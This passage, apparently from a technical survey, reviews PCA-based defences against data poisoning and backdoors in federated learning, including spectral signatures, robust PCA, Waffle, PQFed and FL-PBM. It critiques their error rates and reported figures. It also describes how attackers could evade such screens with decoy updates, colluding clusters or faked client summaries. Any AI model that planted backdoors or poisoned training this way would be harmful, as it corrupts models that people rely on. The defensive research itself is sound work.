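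*Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems* (Jin, Ke and Wang, 2015) analyses the case where only a few coordinates differ between the groups. In this case, the number of differing coordinates replaces $p$ in the limit for detecting that two groups exist, although that limit ignores computing time. The raw parameter count can also overstate the difficulty, so Abbe and colleagues replace it with an effective dimension, which is smaller when parameters tend to vary together.

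### Recovering the scores without the direction

Excluding clients requires their scores, and PCA can recover 100 scores more easily than a direction with 10,000 coordinates. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give a separate formula for each. Above the threshold, in the notation used here, they become

$$\text{scores: } \frac{\beta^2-\gamma}{\beta(\beta+1)}, \qquad \text{direction: } \frac{\beta^2-\gamma}{\beta(\beta+\gamma)}$$

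Each formula gives the squared overlap between the estimate and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The formulas differ only in the last term of the denominator, where the direction formula has $\gamma$ and the score formula has 1. The direction formula agrees with the one in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis*. The next table applies both formulas to a case with 10,000 parameters and 100 clients, 40 percent of them poisoned. Its last column comes from a further calculation that assumes the remaining noise in the scores is normally distributed.

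| Displacement | Strength $\beta$ | Squared overlap, scores | Squared overlap, direction | Error at midpoint threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.1s$ | 12 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 26% |
| $9.1s$ | 20 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 5% |
| $12.9s$ | 40 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.04% |

In the middle row, the estimated direction is about 69 degrees away from the true one, yet the scores sort 95 percent of the clients correctly. Abbe and colleagues explain that many directions can separate the groups without pointing along the difference between their means. The server could also use the estimated direction to classify a client that joins later. Projection shrinks the displacement from $9.1s$ to $3.2s$ but leaves the new client's noise at $s$, so the error is again about 5 percent. However, the server couldn't reliably tell from this direction which parameters the poison had changed, so it would have little evidence to show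 the owner of an excluded client.

### An early guarantee: spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues used the covariance decomposition to defend against backdoors. Their method screens training images in one central dataset, not clients. It trains a network on all the data, including the poisoned images, and takes the network's internal representation of every image with a given label. It then computes the first principal component of these representations, removes the images with the highest squared scores on it, and trains a new network on the rest.

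Their main lemma assumes that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If the poisoned share is $e$ and

$$|d|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{e}$$

then some threshold on the absolute score flags less than a share $e$ of the clean points and misses less than a share $e$ of the poisoned ones. The proof first shows that a displacement this large forces the first component to line up substantially with $d$. It then applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many points can lie far from their group's mean whatever the shape of the distribution. The required displacement is $7.7\sigma$ at a poisoned share of 10 percent and $24.5\sigma$ at 1 percent. Small shares can still do damage: *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which adapts the method to models of program code, reports attacks that always succeed with 1 percent of the data poisoned.

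The guarantee is weak for honest clients. With 10 poisoned clients among 100, almost 9 of the 90 honest ones could be flagged, so the guarantee ensures only that more than half of the flagged clients are poisoned. The algorithm removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned points, so at least a third of the points it removes are clean if that number is right. This matters little when a class has 5,000 images, but the federation of 100 clients would lose at least five honest ones.

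Tran and colleagues state the lemma for any poisoned share below one half, but it fails for large shares because the absolute score measures distance from the overall mean. At 40 percent, that mean lies almost midway between the groups. Suppose the displacement is $3.87\sigma$, just enough to meet the lemma's condition, and each group splits evenly into points one $\sigma$ above and below its mean. The honest points then lie $0.55\sigma$ and $2.55\sigma$ from the overall mean, and the poisoned points lie $1.32\sigma$ and $3.32\sigma$ from it. Any threshold that keeps more than half of the honest points also keeps at least half of the poisoned ones.

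The experiments used 5 and 10 percent, where this matters much less. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned images of planes to the bird images in CIFAR-10, the largest singular value of the representations rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. In most runs with about 500 poisoned images, screening left fewer than ten, and the trigger rarely worked on the retrained network. The same procedure failed on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between pictures obscure the trigger. Training amplifies the trigger inside the network because the trigger predicts the false label so well. A server that screens images before any training lacks this amplification.

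### When the first component misleads

Honest differences between clients can dominate the first component, as in the hospital calculation above. Hartebrodt and Röttger (2022), in *Federated horizontally partitioned principal component analysis for biomedical applications*, ran PCA on 11 separately conducted studies of psoriasis, a skin disease. The leading components separated the samples by study, because each study had collected and processed its samples differently. None of the data was poisoned, so a detector that treated a distant group as malicious would have excluded a legitimate study. The separation was not visible with an approximate version of PCA in which each site sends only a summary of its own leading components. Examining more components makes it less likely that honest differences will hide the poison, but it also increases the chance that an honest client will look unusual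 on at least one of them.

An extreme client can also change the directions of the principal components. PCA works with squared distances, so a client ten times as far from the mean counts a hundred times as much. Suppose 19 of 100 clients send poisoned updates at a displacement of 10 in a low-dimensional summary. They add $0.19 \times 0.81 \times 100 = 15.4$ to the variance along their direction. A twentieth attacker who sends an update 50 away in another direction adds $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 2500 = 24.8$, so the first component aligns with that direction instead. A server that checks only the first component excludes this decoy and admits the other 19 attackers. The server could respond by capping the length of updates or by running PCA again after each exclusion.

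The spread of the poisoned group matters as well as its mean. Clients that send random noise may have the same mean as honest clients but a much larger variance. The noise raises $\Sigma_p$ equally in every direction, so these clients do not stand out along any one principal component, although the length of their updates would identify them. Colluding attackers may send nearly identical updates and form a tight cluster, while honest clients with varied data are scattered around it. A rule that keeps the densest cluster would then keep the attackers.

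Even a correct split doesn't show which group is poisoned. A principal component and its reverse are equally valid, so the sign of a score has no fixed meaning. The error rates in Cai and Zhang and in Abbe and colleagues allow for swapping the two labels, so a method that gets every label backwards counts as perfect. Suppose a split is 95 percent correct within each group, with 60 honest and 40 poisoned clients. If the server keeps the wrong side, it trains on 38 poisoned clients and 3 honest ones.

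Keeping the larger group assumes that most clients are honest. The alternative is to use outside information to identify the honest group. Singh and Vaswani (2023) note in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* that methods for detecting attackers among clients with differing data assume the server has its own trustworthy dataset.

### What robust PCA changes

Robust PCA is designed to keep corrupted data from distorting the principal components. Lerman and Maunu (2018), in *An Overview of Robust Subspace Recovery*, warn that the name covers two problems, one where scattered entries of the data table are wrong and one where whole data points are wrong. A poisoned client is an example of the second. Methods for this problem assume that honest points lie on or near a low-dimensional subspace. They fit that subspace and treat points far from it as outliers, which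 here would be the suspected poisoned clients.

One approach minimises the sum of distances to the subspace instead of the sum of squared distances, so a client ten times as far away counts ten times as much rather than a hundred times. Solving this exactly is computationally intractable in general, but Lerman and Maunu describe an approximation that repeats ordinary PCA, weighting each point by the inverse of its distance from the previous fit. Singh and Vaswani apply a related idea to the case where clients compute the components jointly and some send false results. Their server takes a kind of median of the clients' subspaces, which tolerates up to 40 percent malicious clients but requires the honest clients' data to be nearly alike.

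Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, offer a method that also names the outliers. They arrange the data in a matrix $M$ with one column per point and split it into $L + C$ by minimising

$$\|L\|_* + \lambda\,\|C\|_{1,2}$$

The first term is the sum of the singular values of $L$, which favours a matrix whose columns share a few directions. The second adds up the lengths of the columns of $C$, which favours leaving most columns at zero. ($\lambda$ is here a weight, no longer a variance.) Points with non-zero columns in $C$ are the outliers. Without noise, the method finds exactly the outliers that lie outside the honest subspace if

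$$\frac{e}{1-e} \le \frac{9}{121\,\mu r}$$

Here $r$ is the dimension of the honest subspace, and $\mu$, which is 1 at best, measures how unevenly honest points represent its directions. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. The guarantee covers a poisoned share of at most 6.9 percent when $r$ is 1 and 1.5 percent when $r$ is 5. With noise, the limit drops below 1 percent even for $r = 1$, and recovery is only approximate. These bounds are conservative, and the method may work beyond them, but Lerman and Maunu found that the recommended $\lambda$ performed badly in their tests and chose another value.

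Xu and colleagues also show that no algorithm can succeed in general once the outliers' share reaches $1/(r+1)$. For example, suppose honest clients come in five equally large types, each with its own direction, and a poisoned group of the same size has a sixth direction. All six groups look equally legitimate, so a poisoned share of one sixth, or about 17 percent, is too much. Without outside information, a federation with more types of honest clients can tolerate only a smaller poisoned share.

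The method can't detect a poisoned client whose update lies inside the honest subspace, because such an update has no residual. The guarantee also no longer applies when a single honest client, such as the only hospital that treats a rare disease, alone represents one of the subspace's directions, because this makes $\mu$ too large. The server can't distinguish that hospital from an outlier using the updates alone.

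## Experiments that screen client data before the first round

Licciardi and colleagues tested whether Waffle, their pre-trained classifier, can recognise poisoned clients before training begins, using one short summary per client. They report both how well Waffle separates poisoned clients from honest ones and how accurate the shared model becomes, so readers can see how wrongly excluding honest clients affects the model's accuracy.

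### From a client's images to 16 numbers

Each client first runs PCA on its own images. A principal component of a set of images has one entry per pixel, so it is itself a kind of picture, showing a pattern along which the images vary. The client takes the $r$ leading components $v_i$ and adds them together, weighting each by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{r} \lambda_j}$$

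With two components and eigenvalues of 30 and 10, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

Independent noise of equal strength on every pixel makes the weights in this sum more equal but leaves the true components unchanged, because it adds the same variance in every direction. If the added variance is 10, the eigenvalues become 40 and 20 and the weights 0.67 and 0.33. But a client with a few hundred images can only estimate its components, and some of the noise appears in the estimates as grain. Blur removes fine detail from the images and therefore from their components.

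The client then applies one of two transforms that measure texture. The Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine detail. Blur weakens the fine waves, while noise adds to waves of every size. However, a slight warp of the picture can also change the strength of the fine waves greatly. The wavelet scattering transform passes small wave-shaped filters over the picture, in three sizes and six orientations, and averages the strength of each response over neighbourhoods about eight pixels wide. As a result, small shifts and warps change the output only slightly. The transform also never increases the distance between two pictures, so it magnifies neither harmless variation nor faint corruption.

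In the wavelet variant, the client sends just 16 numbers, and only once. An ordinary update can have more than a million entries, and the client sends a new update in every round it joins.

One weakness of the weighted sum is that the formula doesn't fix the sign of each component. Two clients with nearly the same data might therefore compute $0.75v_1 + 0.25v_2$ and $0.75v_1 - 0.25v_2$, which are different pictures. Taking absolute values at the end, as Waffle does, removes the difference if the whole sum is reversed, but not if only one component is. The classifier has to learn to tolerate the remaining differences from its training examples.

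### Training the classifier on simulated damage

The server needs public images of the same kind and resolution as the clients' images. In each of 100 passes, it simulates a new set of clients, half with clean images and half with corrupted ones. It varies the noise strength between 0.5 and 2.0 and the blur width between 3 and 19 pixels. It then computes the same summaries that real clients would send and trains a small neural network to distinguish clean clients from corrupted ones. Licciardi and colleagues argue that the public images need not show the same classes of object as the clients' images, because the classifier detects damaged texture rather than content.

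The clean clients in these examples have no added noise, and the noisy ones have a strength of at least 0.5, so nothing covers the range in between. The noisy picture that the paper prints as an illustration has a strength of only 0.2. A client with a slightly grainy camera also falls in this range, and whether it is excluded depends on where the network happens to set the boundary between clean and noisy. The paper acknowledges that weak noise may be natural and that someone must decide what level counts as malicious. Training on equal numbers of clean and corrupted clients also suits a federation with many poisoned clients better than one with few.

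### A federation of nearly identical clients

The main experiments use 100 clients and three image datasets. FashionMNIST has grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes. Either 40 or 90 of the clients are poisoned with noise or blur. Ten clients take part in each of 500 rounds, and the shared model is LeNet-5, a small, old image network.

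Honest clients' class mixes follow a Dirichlet distribution with an alpha of 1,000. By the variance formula given earlier, a CIFAR-10 client with 500 images then has about 50 of each class, with a standard deviation of about 5. Honest clients are therefore almost interchangeable. False exclusions should be rare, because no honest client looks unusual, and should do little harm, because the remaining honest clients have similar data.

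### How many honest clients the detector removed

Licciardi and colleagues report precision and recall but no counts, so the counts here are calculated from those rates. On CIFAR-100 with 40 poisoned clients, the Fourier variant has a recall of 89.7 percent, so it catches about 36 of the 40. Its precision is 40.5 percent, so it flags about 89 clients in total, of which about 53 are honest.

The table does the same for all three image datasets and adds the shared model's accuracy under plain averaging. The last column gives the accuracy when only the honest clients train, which is what a perfect filter would achieve. The paper doesn't state the poisoned share for these accuracies, so 40 percent is assumed here, the share given for another comparison with the same numbers.

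| Images and variant | Honest clients excluded (of 60) | Poisoned clients missed (of 40) | Poisoned share after screening | Accuracy without detector | Accuracy with detector | Accuracy with perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, wavelet | 1 | 17 | 22% | 73.7% | 74.9% | 75.5% |
| FashionMNIST, Fourier | 18 | 12 | 23% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, wavelet | 1 | 3 | 5% | 48.7% | 49.6% | 50.3% |
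| CIFAR-10, Fourier | 17 | 2 | 4% | 48.7% | 47.1% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-100, wavelet | 2 | 10 | 15% | 16.4% | 16.5% | 17.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Fourier | 53 | 4 | 36% | 16.4% | 11.6% | 17.0% |

The Fourier variant's result on CIFAR-100 is the clearest case of damage. The detector flags 90 percent of the poisoned clients but also 88 percent of the honest ones, so it barely distinguishes the two groups. About 11 clients remain, 4 of them poisoned. The poisoned share falls only from 40 to 36 percent, while the federation loses most of its clean data. If the 50,000 training images were split evenly, the seven remaining honest clients would hold about 35 images per class between them, compared with 300 for all 60. Accuracy drops by 4.8 points, while a perfect filter could have raised it by only 0.6.

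The same variant also does worse than no filter on CIFAR-10, although it removes all but two of the poisoned clients. The wavelet variant misses slightly more of them but keeps 16 more honest clients, and its model is 2.5 points more accurate. Most of that difference is probably due to the loss of honest clients. In the averaging theory above, losing 17 of 60 interchangeable clients raises the variance by 40 percent, and longer training with smaller steps can make up for that. But removing a real client also removes its training examples, which changing the step size can't replace.

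The count of 17 excluded honest clients, together with the reported recall and precision, implies a detection accuracy of about 81 percent, but the paper reports 67 percent. The 67 percent is probably a mistake, because the reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is consistent with both. If the 67 percent is right and the precision is wrong, the detector excluded about 31 honest clients.

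It is unclear why the Fourier variant fails so badly on one set of colour photographs and much less on another. In a plot of the CIFAR-10 summaries, honest, noisy and blurred clients form visibly separate groups for both variants. The summaries therefore contained most of the information needed to sort the clients, yet the classifier excluded more than a quarter of the honest ones. Licciardi and colleagues attribute this to the Fourier transform's sensitivity to small warps. The boundary learned on public images may instead lie in the wrong place for the clients' images, which would be a risk for any detector trained in advance.

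### What the accuracy figures can support

The wavelet variant does much better, losing only one or two honest clients, which fits the published claim that it removes malicious clients "without compromising benign contributions". Its measured accuracy gains are 1.2 points on FashionMNIST, 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, but in each case the error bars with and without the detector overlap. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 49.6 ± 0.3 with the detector and 48.7 ± 1.3 without it. Under plain averaging, the Fourier variant's loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 is the only change for which the error bars are far apart.

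Part of the difficulty is that the poisoning did little harm. Forty clients with strongly corrupted images lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on FashionMNIST, 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. The labels were still correct, and the model evidently learned something from the damaged images, or at least wasn't misled much by them. A filter can recover at most the accuracy lost to poisoning, so these tests show a filter's harm much more clearly than its benefit.

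Licciardi and colleagues also ran Waffle before four robust averaging rules. Their results are more mixed than their claim that it improves every rule. With the wavelet variant, accuracy rises in seven of the twelve combinations of rule and image set and falls in five, including all four on CIFAR-100. Most of these changes are within the error bars. The largest fall, from 73.8 to 70.2 percent on FashionMNIST, occurs with Krum, which keeps only the most central update in each round.

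A test on text gives better evidence in favour of screening. The model classified texts by sentiment, and the poisoned clients, again 40 of 100, scrambled the numbers that represent each word and added noise. The damage was larger, with accuracy falling from 44.8 to 38.5 percent. The wavelet variant raised it to 42.7 percent, recovering two thirds of the loss, and the error bars with and without the detector do not overlap. Precision was 100 percent and the F1 score 0.73, which implies that the detector caught only about 23 of the 40 poisoned clients. But it excluded no honest clients, and the gain in accuracy made it well worth using. This is a single experiment, however, and its honest clients may have been as alike as those in the image tests.

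### When nine clients in ten are poisoned

Licciardi and colleagues present the tests with 90 poisoned clients as evidence that Waffle works even when attackers are a large majority, citing the wavelet variant's 100 percent precision on all three image sets. At this base rate, however, high precision is very weak evidence, because a detector that flagged every client would have a precision of 90 percent.

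| Images and variant | Precision | Honest clients excluded (of 10) | Poisoned clients missed (of 90) | Poisoned share after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, wavelet | 100% | 0 | 46 | 82% |
| FashionMNIST, Fourier | 94% | 4 | 26 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, wavelet | 100% | 0 | 15 | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, Fourier | 89% | 10 | 4 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, wavelet | 100% | 0 | 29 | 74% |
| CIFAR-100, Fourier | 88% | 9 or 10 | 10 | about 100% |

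The Fourier variant's 89 percent on CIFAR-10 is what one would expect if it excluded all ten honest clients, which would leave a federation of four poisoned clients. The reported detection accuracy of 86 percent is consistent with this, since it equals the share of clients that the detector correctly flagged, which implies that it correctly admitted no honest clients.

The wavelet variant's perfect precision means it excluded none of the ten honest clients, which is a real achievement with so few. But its recall on FashionMNIST is 49 percent, so 46 poisoned clients join the ten honest ones and the pool is still 82 percent poisoned. By the first lemma, the shift in the average depends on this share and would shrink by less than a tenth. Even in the best case, CIFAR-10, most of the admitted clients are poisoned, so a robust average that relies on an honest majority would still fail. The paper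 reports no model accuracy at this poisoned share, so it is unknown whether screening helped the model.

### Another kind of damage, and numbers that repeat

To test Waffle on damage other than noise and blur, Licciardi and colleagues blacked out half of each image in small random blocks. They describe detection as almost perfect, but their evidence is the shared model's accuracy, not precision or recall. With the wavelet variant, the model reached 75.4 percent on FashionMNIST, 49.8 on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on CIFAR-100, all within half a percentage point of its accuracy with a perfect filter. The Fourier variant, which was so harmful on CIFAR-100 under noise and blur, reached 16.3 percent on that dataset with blacked-out images. The paper doesn't say whether the server first added blacked-out images to the classifier's training examples. If it didn't, the result would be impressive, because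 the classifier would have recognised a type of damage it wasn't trained on.

The undefended accuracy under the block attack is identical to that under noise and blur on all three image sets, including the decimals and error bars. Such different attacks are very unlikely to reduce accuracy by exactly the same amount, so at least one set of baselines probably belongs to the other experiment. The gains from screening under the block attack are therefore uncertain.

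A similar problem affects a comparison with two detectors that monitor clients during training: FLDetector, described earlier, and VAEDetector, a neural network that has learned what ordinary updates look like. The comparison is labeled as the block attack, but its figures for Waffle are those reported for noise and blur. Both detectors do worse than undefended averaging on every image set (on CIFAR-10, for example, FLDetector reaches 45.4 percent, against 48.7 for undefended averaging). They may have excluded many honest clients, but the paper does not report how many.

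### Honest clients whose data differ

None of these experiments includes honest clients with unusual data. Licciardi and colleagues justify this by saying that class imbalance doesn't affect Waffle, and that the randomly assembled training clients are already varied enough that the classifier would learn nothing new from further imbalance.

Later work by the first author makes the first reason doubtful. *RIPPLE in Still Water* (Licciardi, 2026) uses nearly the same summary for the opposite purpose, sorting honest clients by what their data contain. Each client again computes an eigenvalue-weighted sum of principal components, but now adds the average image before applying the wavelet transform. A network trained on simulated clients with different class mixes then predicts from the summary which groups a client belongs to, and the server trains one model per group. The best version reached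 64.9 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.4 for a single averaged model, and 51.8 percent on landmark photographs divided by photographer, compared with 38.0.

A summary that carries enough information to group clients by content must change when the content changes. Some of that information may come from the average image, which Waffle leaves out, and a classifier can learn to ignore differences that don't matter. The experiments with identical clients can't show whether Waffle's classifier does so, and the question remains open. The detector might plausibly exclude an honest client that takes most of its photographs at night, because low light makes the images grainy. If there are several such clients, it could exclude them together, which is the most damaging kind of false exclusion.

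The two papers also treat the same fault differently. Waffle lists miscalibrated sensors among the problems that a server should catch. In the later paper, Licciardi recommends the wavelet transform because it keeps the summaries of two clients close together when the clients differ only by a miscalibrated sensor. Both positions can hold, since the transform suppresses smooth distortions but still responds to grain. However, a server operator would need to know which faults the summary hides.

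*PQFed* (Yue, Li and colleagues, 2025) deliberately excludes honest clients whose data are too different. It considers one client, such as a hospital with a particular patient population, that wants partners for training a model suited to its own data. The server fits a PCA with 50 components to 500 public images and sends it to every client. The clients all project their images onto these same components, which makes their results directly comparable and avoids the problem of reversed components. They add random noise for privacy and send the results back. The server groups all the points into 15 clusters, records how each client's images are distributed over the clusters, and measures how much one client's distribution would have to move to match another's. It then recommends the clients within a chosen distance of the one seeking partners.

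| Who trains with the target client (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on the target's own data |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 46.7% |
| 4 dissimilar clients | 51.7% |
| 4 similar clients | 72.3% |
| 4 similar and 5 dissimilar clients | 63.0% |
| 4 similar and 15 dissimilar clients | 60.2% |

Every client in this experiment is honest, and leaving out 15 of them raises the target's accuracy by 12 points. The test favours the method somewhat, because Yue and colleagues built the similar and dissimilar clients from the same kind of PCA clusters that the server later uses to compare them. They also measure accuracy only for the target, although the 15 excluded clients presumably want a model too and lose out by being excluded. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, warn that heavily biased selection may degrade learning, although leaving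 out clients with noisy or unusual data can help.

Dissimilar clients can still help the target client, which did better with four of them than with none. When Yue and colleagues added partners one at a time in order of increasing dissimilarity, accuracy under federated averaging peaked once the group included a client that was 40 percent dissimilar. Their stricter threshold of 30 percent would have excluded that useful partner. With two other training rules, accuracy peaked later, at 50 and 60 percent.

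A large distance between summaries may come from a broken camera or a different subject, so the distance alone is little help in identifying the cause. Waffle uses a classifier trained on examples to try to identify it. *PQFed* doesn't need to, because either cause is a reason to choose other clients, and the PQFed study includes no poisoned clients.

### Wrong labels, and filtering images instead of clients

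Waffle computes its summary from images alone, so a client that relabels every 0 as a 9 sends the same 16 numbers as it would with correct labels. It is less clear whether Waffle would detect backdoors, which Licciardi and colleagues did not test. The trigger alters some images, but a small patch on a fraction of them may hardly change the leading components.

*FL-PBM* addresses backdoors by applying PCA to the images of each label separately. Each client adds a harmless pattern to all images of a label as a common reference, projects them onto their leading principal components and fits a mixture of two Gaussians to split them into two clusters. It treats the larger cluster as clean and removes the smaller one from training, then takes the harmless pattern off again. The first principal component of the removed images shows what they have in common, which is likely the trigger. The client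 blurs that region in the remaining images closest to the removed cluster.

To limit needless removals, the client accepts the split only if the average silhouette score exceeds 0.9. For an image at average distance $a$ from its own cluster and $b$ from the other, the score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, so a score of 0.9 means the other cluster is ten times as far away. Ordinary variation among clean images should rarely pass this test. If a mistake happens, an honest client loses some images but stays in the federation. For example, a hospital could lose a tenth of its scans of a rare disease and still contribute the rest.

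The experiments use photographs of German and Belgian traffic signs in ten classes. In every round, 30 percent of the clients are malicious, and the backdoor trigger is a small translucent triangle. Under plain averaging, the backdoor worked on more than 90 percent of the German test images that carried the trigger. With the filter, after 200 rounds, it worked on about 5 percent or fewer, and the model classified more than 93 percent of clean images correctly. When each client held only three to six classes, the backdoor almost never worked, and the model classified between 86 and 90 percent of clean images correctly.

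These results are much stronger than those Tran and colleagues obtained with PCA on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between pictures hid the trigger. This may be because the poisoned images differ from the clean ones in more than the trigger. A stop sign relabelled as a speed limit is grouped with speed limit signs, and PCA within one label can pick up that difference even without the triangle. If so, the method might also catch plain label flipping, at least where the classes look as distinct as traffic signs do, but *FL-PBM* doesn't test this.

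The rule that the larger cluster is clean can fail. In the uneven split, German-sign clients hold between 100 and 200 images per class, and attackers poison between 30 and 70 percent of the class they start from. An attacker who moves 140 of 200 images into a class with 100 clean ones makes the poisoned images the majority there. The filter would then remove the clean images and keep the poisoned ones. The published results do not include the number of clean images removed or a run without attackers, so the harm from the filter's mistakes is hard to assess. It may be modest, since halfway through a run with several triggers, clean accuracy was a little over 90 percent with the filter and about 93 percent with plain averaging.

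### Summaries that clients compute themselves

All these schemes depend on what clients report about data that the server never sees. An attacker, unlike a client with a failing sensor, has a reason to lie, and can easily fool Waffle. Someone who adds noise to a set of images still has the originals, and can run the same program on those and send the resulting 16 numbers. Licciardi and colleagues do not test this, so their results apply only to faults and to the few attackers who tell the truth about their data.

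The weakness is well known in work on choosing clients for other reasons. *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies* (2025) proposes picking clients that bring the combined mix of classes close to a target, based on a distance that each client computes and reports. It acknowledges that a malicious client could report a very small distance and be selected repeatedly. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) makes the broader point that attackers can try to exploit any selection rule. A rule that prefers small updates, for example, admits an attacker who plants a backdoor in very small steps. Honest clients with unusual data don't disguise it, so a filter that attackers can deceive may exclude mainly honest clients.

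More detailed reports would be harder to fake consistently, but they reveal more about the data. *PQFed* measures this trade-off. Its clients add noise according to a privacy budget, where a smaller budget means more noise. The noise protects the clients but also hides the differences a server would need to see. The measured distance between two completely dissimilar CIFAR-10 clients is 1.16 without noise, 0.93 at a budget of 10, and only 0.28 at a budget of 1. An attacker who already has the PCA values of an image can tell that it belongs to a client's data in about 20 percent of cases at a budget of 10, and in 7 or 8 percent at a budget of 1. Yue and colleagues choose a budget of 10.

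*FL-PBM* instead assumes that clients run the filter in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose programs the device's owner can't alter. The filter then works as designed on the images it receives, but the client can still train on different images unless training also runs in the protected area. Even with both protected, an attacker could still defeat this by pointing a camera at misleading scenes. The reported experiments tested only the filter, not the hardware protection. An attacker who gets past a data check still has to send updates, and those can't be entirely harmless if the attack is to work.

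## Experiments that apply PCA to the clients' updates

Screening updates can catch wrong labels and dishonest attackers that Waffle would miss, but the server can't assess a client until that client has trained at least once.

### The original method: one class and two components

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, proposed the method that much of the later work builds on. It targets label flipping, where examples of one class are relabelled as another, such as dogs as cats. The last layer of an image classifier has one output per class, and the server keeps only the parameters that feed the output of the suspected class. It collects the changes in these parameters from many clients and rounds, rescales each parameter to mean zero and unit variance, and projects the result onto two principal components. Someone then looks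 for two clusters in the plot. If the server doesn't know which class is under attack, it repeats the analysis for every class.

The experiments divided CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST into IID shares among 50 clients and ran for 200 rounds, with five clients taking part in each round. In all eight published plots, with between 2 and 20 percent of clients poisoned, the malicious updates form a visibly separate cluster. But Tolpegin and colleagues set no threshold and report no error rates, so it is unknown how many honest clients the method would wrongly exclude.

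The plots also don't show detection at the start of training, because they pool about 950 updates, or 19 per client, from all rounds after the tenth. When 2 percent of the clients are poisoned, there is only one poisoned client, and its "cluster" consists of its own updates from about 19 rounds. A server acting on the first round would have only five updates, with a 90 percent chance that none came from the poisoned client.

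Pooling also makes the direction of the poison easier to find. By the threshold for high-dimensional data given earlier, the smallest displacement that PCA can detect is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of updates. If the updates were independent, PCA could detect a displacement nearly four times smaller with 950 updates than with five.

### Which parameters reveal flipped labels

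In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) object that the original tests covered only IID data and simple models. They explain why the last layer is informative and show in plots when it is insufficient.

For one training image, the error at output $i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. Suppose the image shows a cat, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.3. With the correct label, the errors are −0.4 at the cat output and +0.3 at the dog output. If an attacker has relabelled the image as a dog, the errors are +0.6 and −0.7. The two labels push these outputs in opposite directions, but the errors at all other outputs are the same.

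Jebreel and colleagues had one client train an 11-million-parameter network twice on the same data, once with the original labels and once with cats relabelled as dogs.

| Part of the update | Angle between the honest and poisoned versions |
|---|---|
| Whole update | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 69° |
| Cat and dog outputs only | 115° |
| The other eight outputs | 18° |

The published lengths and angles imply that the output layer accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the squared distance between the two whole updates. PCA on whole updates would therefore mostly pick up differences in the other layers. In plots of 20 clients, 6 of them poisoned, whole updates from this network did not separate the poisoned clients from the honest ones, even with IID data. Whole updates did separate them for a digit classifier with only 22,000 parameters.

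With moderately uneven data (an alpha of 1), the whole output layer no longer gave a clear separation for the large network either; only the parameters of the two affected classes did. The results in *FL-Defender* (2022) are somewhat more favourable to PCA. In its tests with 20 clients, the first two principal components of the last layer separated poisoned from honest updates, which the unreduced last layer did not, but other features built from the same layer separated them better.

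Honest clients without cats are a problem for all these methods because their images, like an attacker's relabelled cats, produce only positive errors at the cat output. Jebreel and colleagues show this in an extreme case, where each client holds images of only one digit and four of the ten clients with sevens relabel them as ones. The four attackers lie very close to the honest clients that hold ones.

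Their own defence clusters such data with a different method that determines the number of groups automatically, and it treats any client outside all groups as suspect. Because a group must have at least two members, this can catch a lone attacker, but it would also exclude the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

### Letting k-means make the decision

A server can't rely on someone inspecting a plot in every round. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *RFLBAT*, automate the decision with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages. In each round, the server:

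1. reduces the whole updates to two principal components;
2. removes any client whose total distance to the others is more than ten times the median;
3. divides the remaining clients into clusters with k-means;
4. measures how closely the original updates in each cluster point in the same direction, and keeps only the cluster where they agree least;
5. removes outliers from that cluster with a stricter limit of four times the median, and averages the rest.

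The fourth step relies on attackers sharing a goal, which makes their updates more alike than those of honest clients. It doesn't require an honest majority. The outlier filter removes a client for one round only, and the clustering also starts afresh each round. This suits the experiments, where the malicious clients could change from round to round. But an honest client with unusual data would probably fall into a rejected cluster repeatedly.

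The tests covered backdoors in digit images, handwritten characters and food reviews, with 10, 50 or 90 of 100 clients poisoned. On IID digits with 90 poisoned clients, the backdoor worked 0.5 percent of the time with PCA, and accuracy was 91.8 percent. With each of four robust averaging rules, the backdoor worked almost every time. The attack was conspicuous because half of every training batch on a poisoned client carried the trigger.

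Wang and colleagues don't count the honest clients they excluded, but they acknowledge excluding some when data were uneven. With 90 poisoned clients and digits distributed unevenly across clients, their method's accuracy fell to 86.3 percent, while the other rules reached between 89 and 91 percent. They attribute the gap to honest updates that fell outside the chosen cluster. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other rules also learned from the clean half of the attackers' data, and even a perfect filter would have removed that half.

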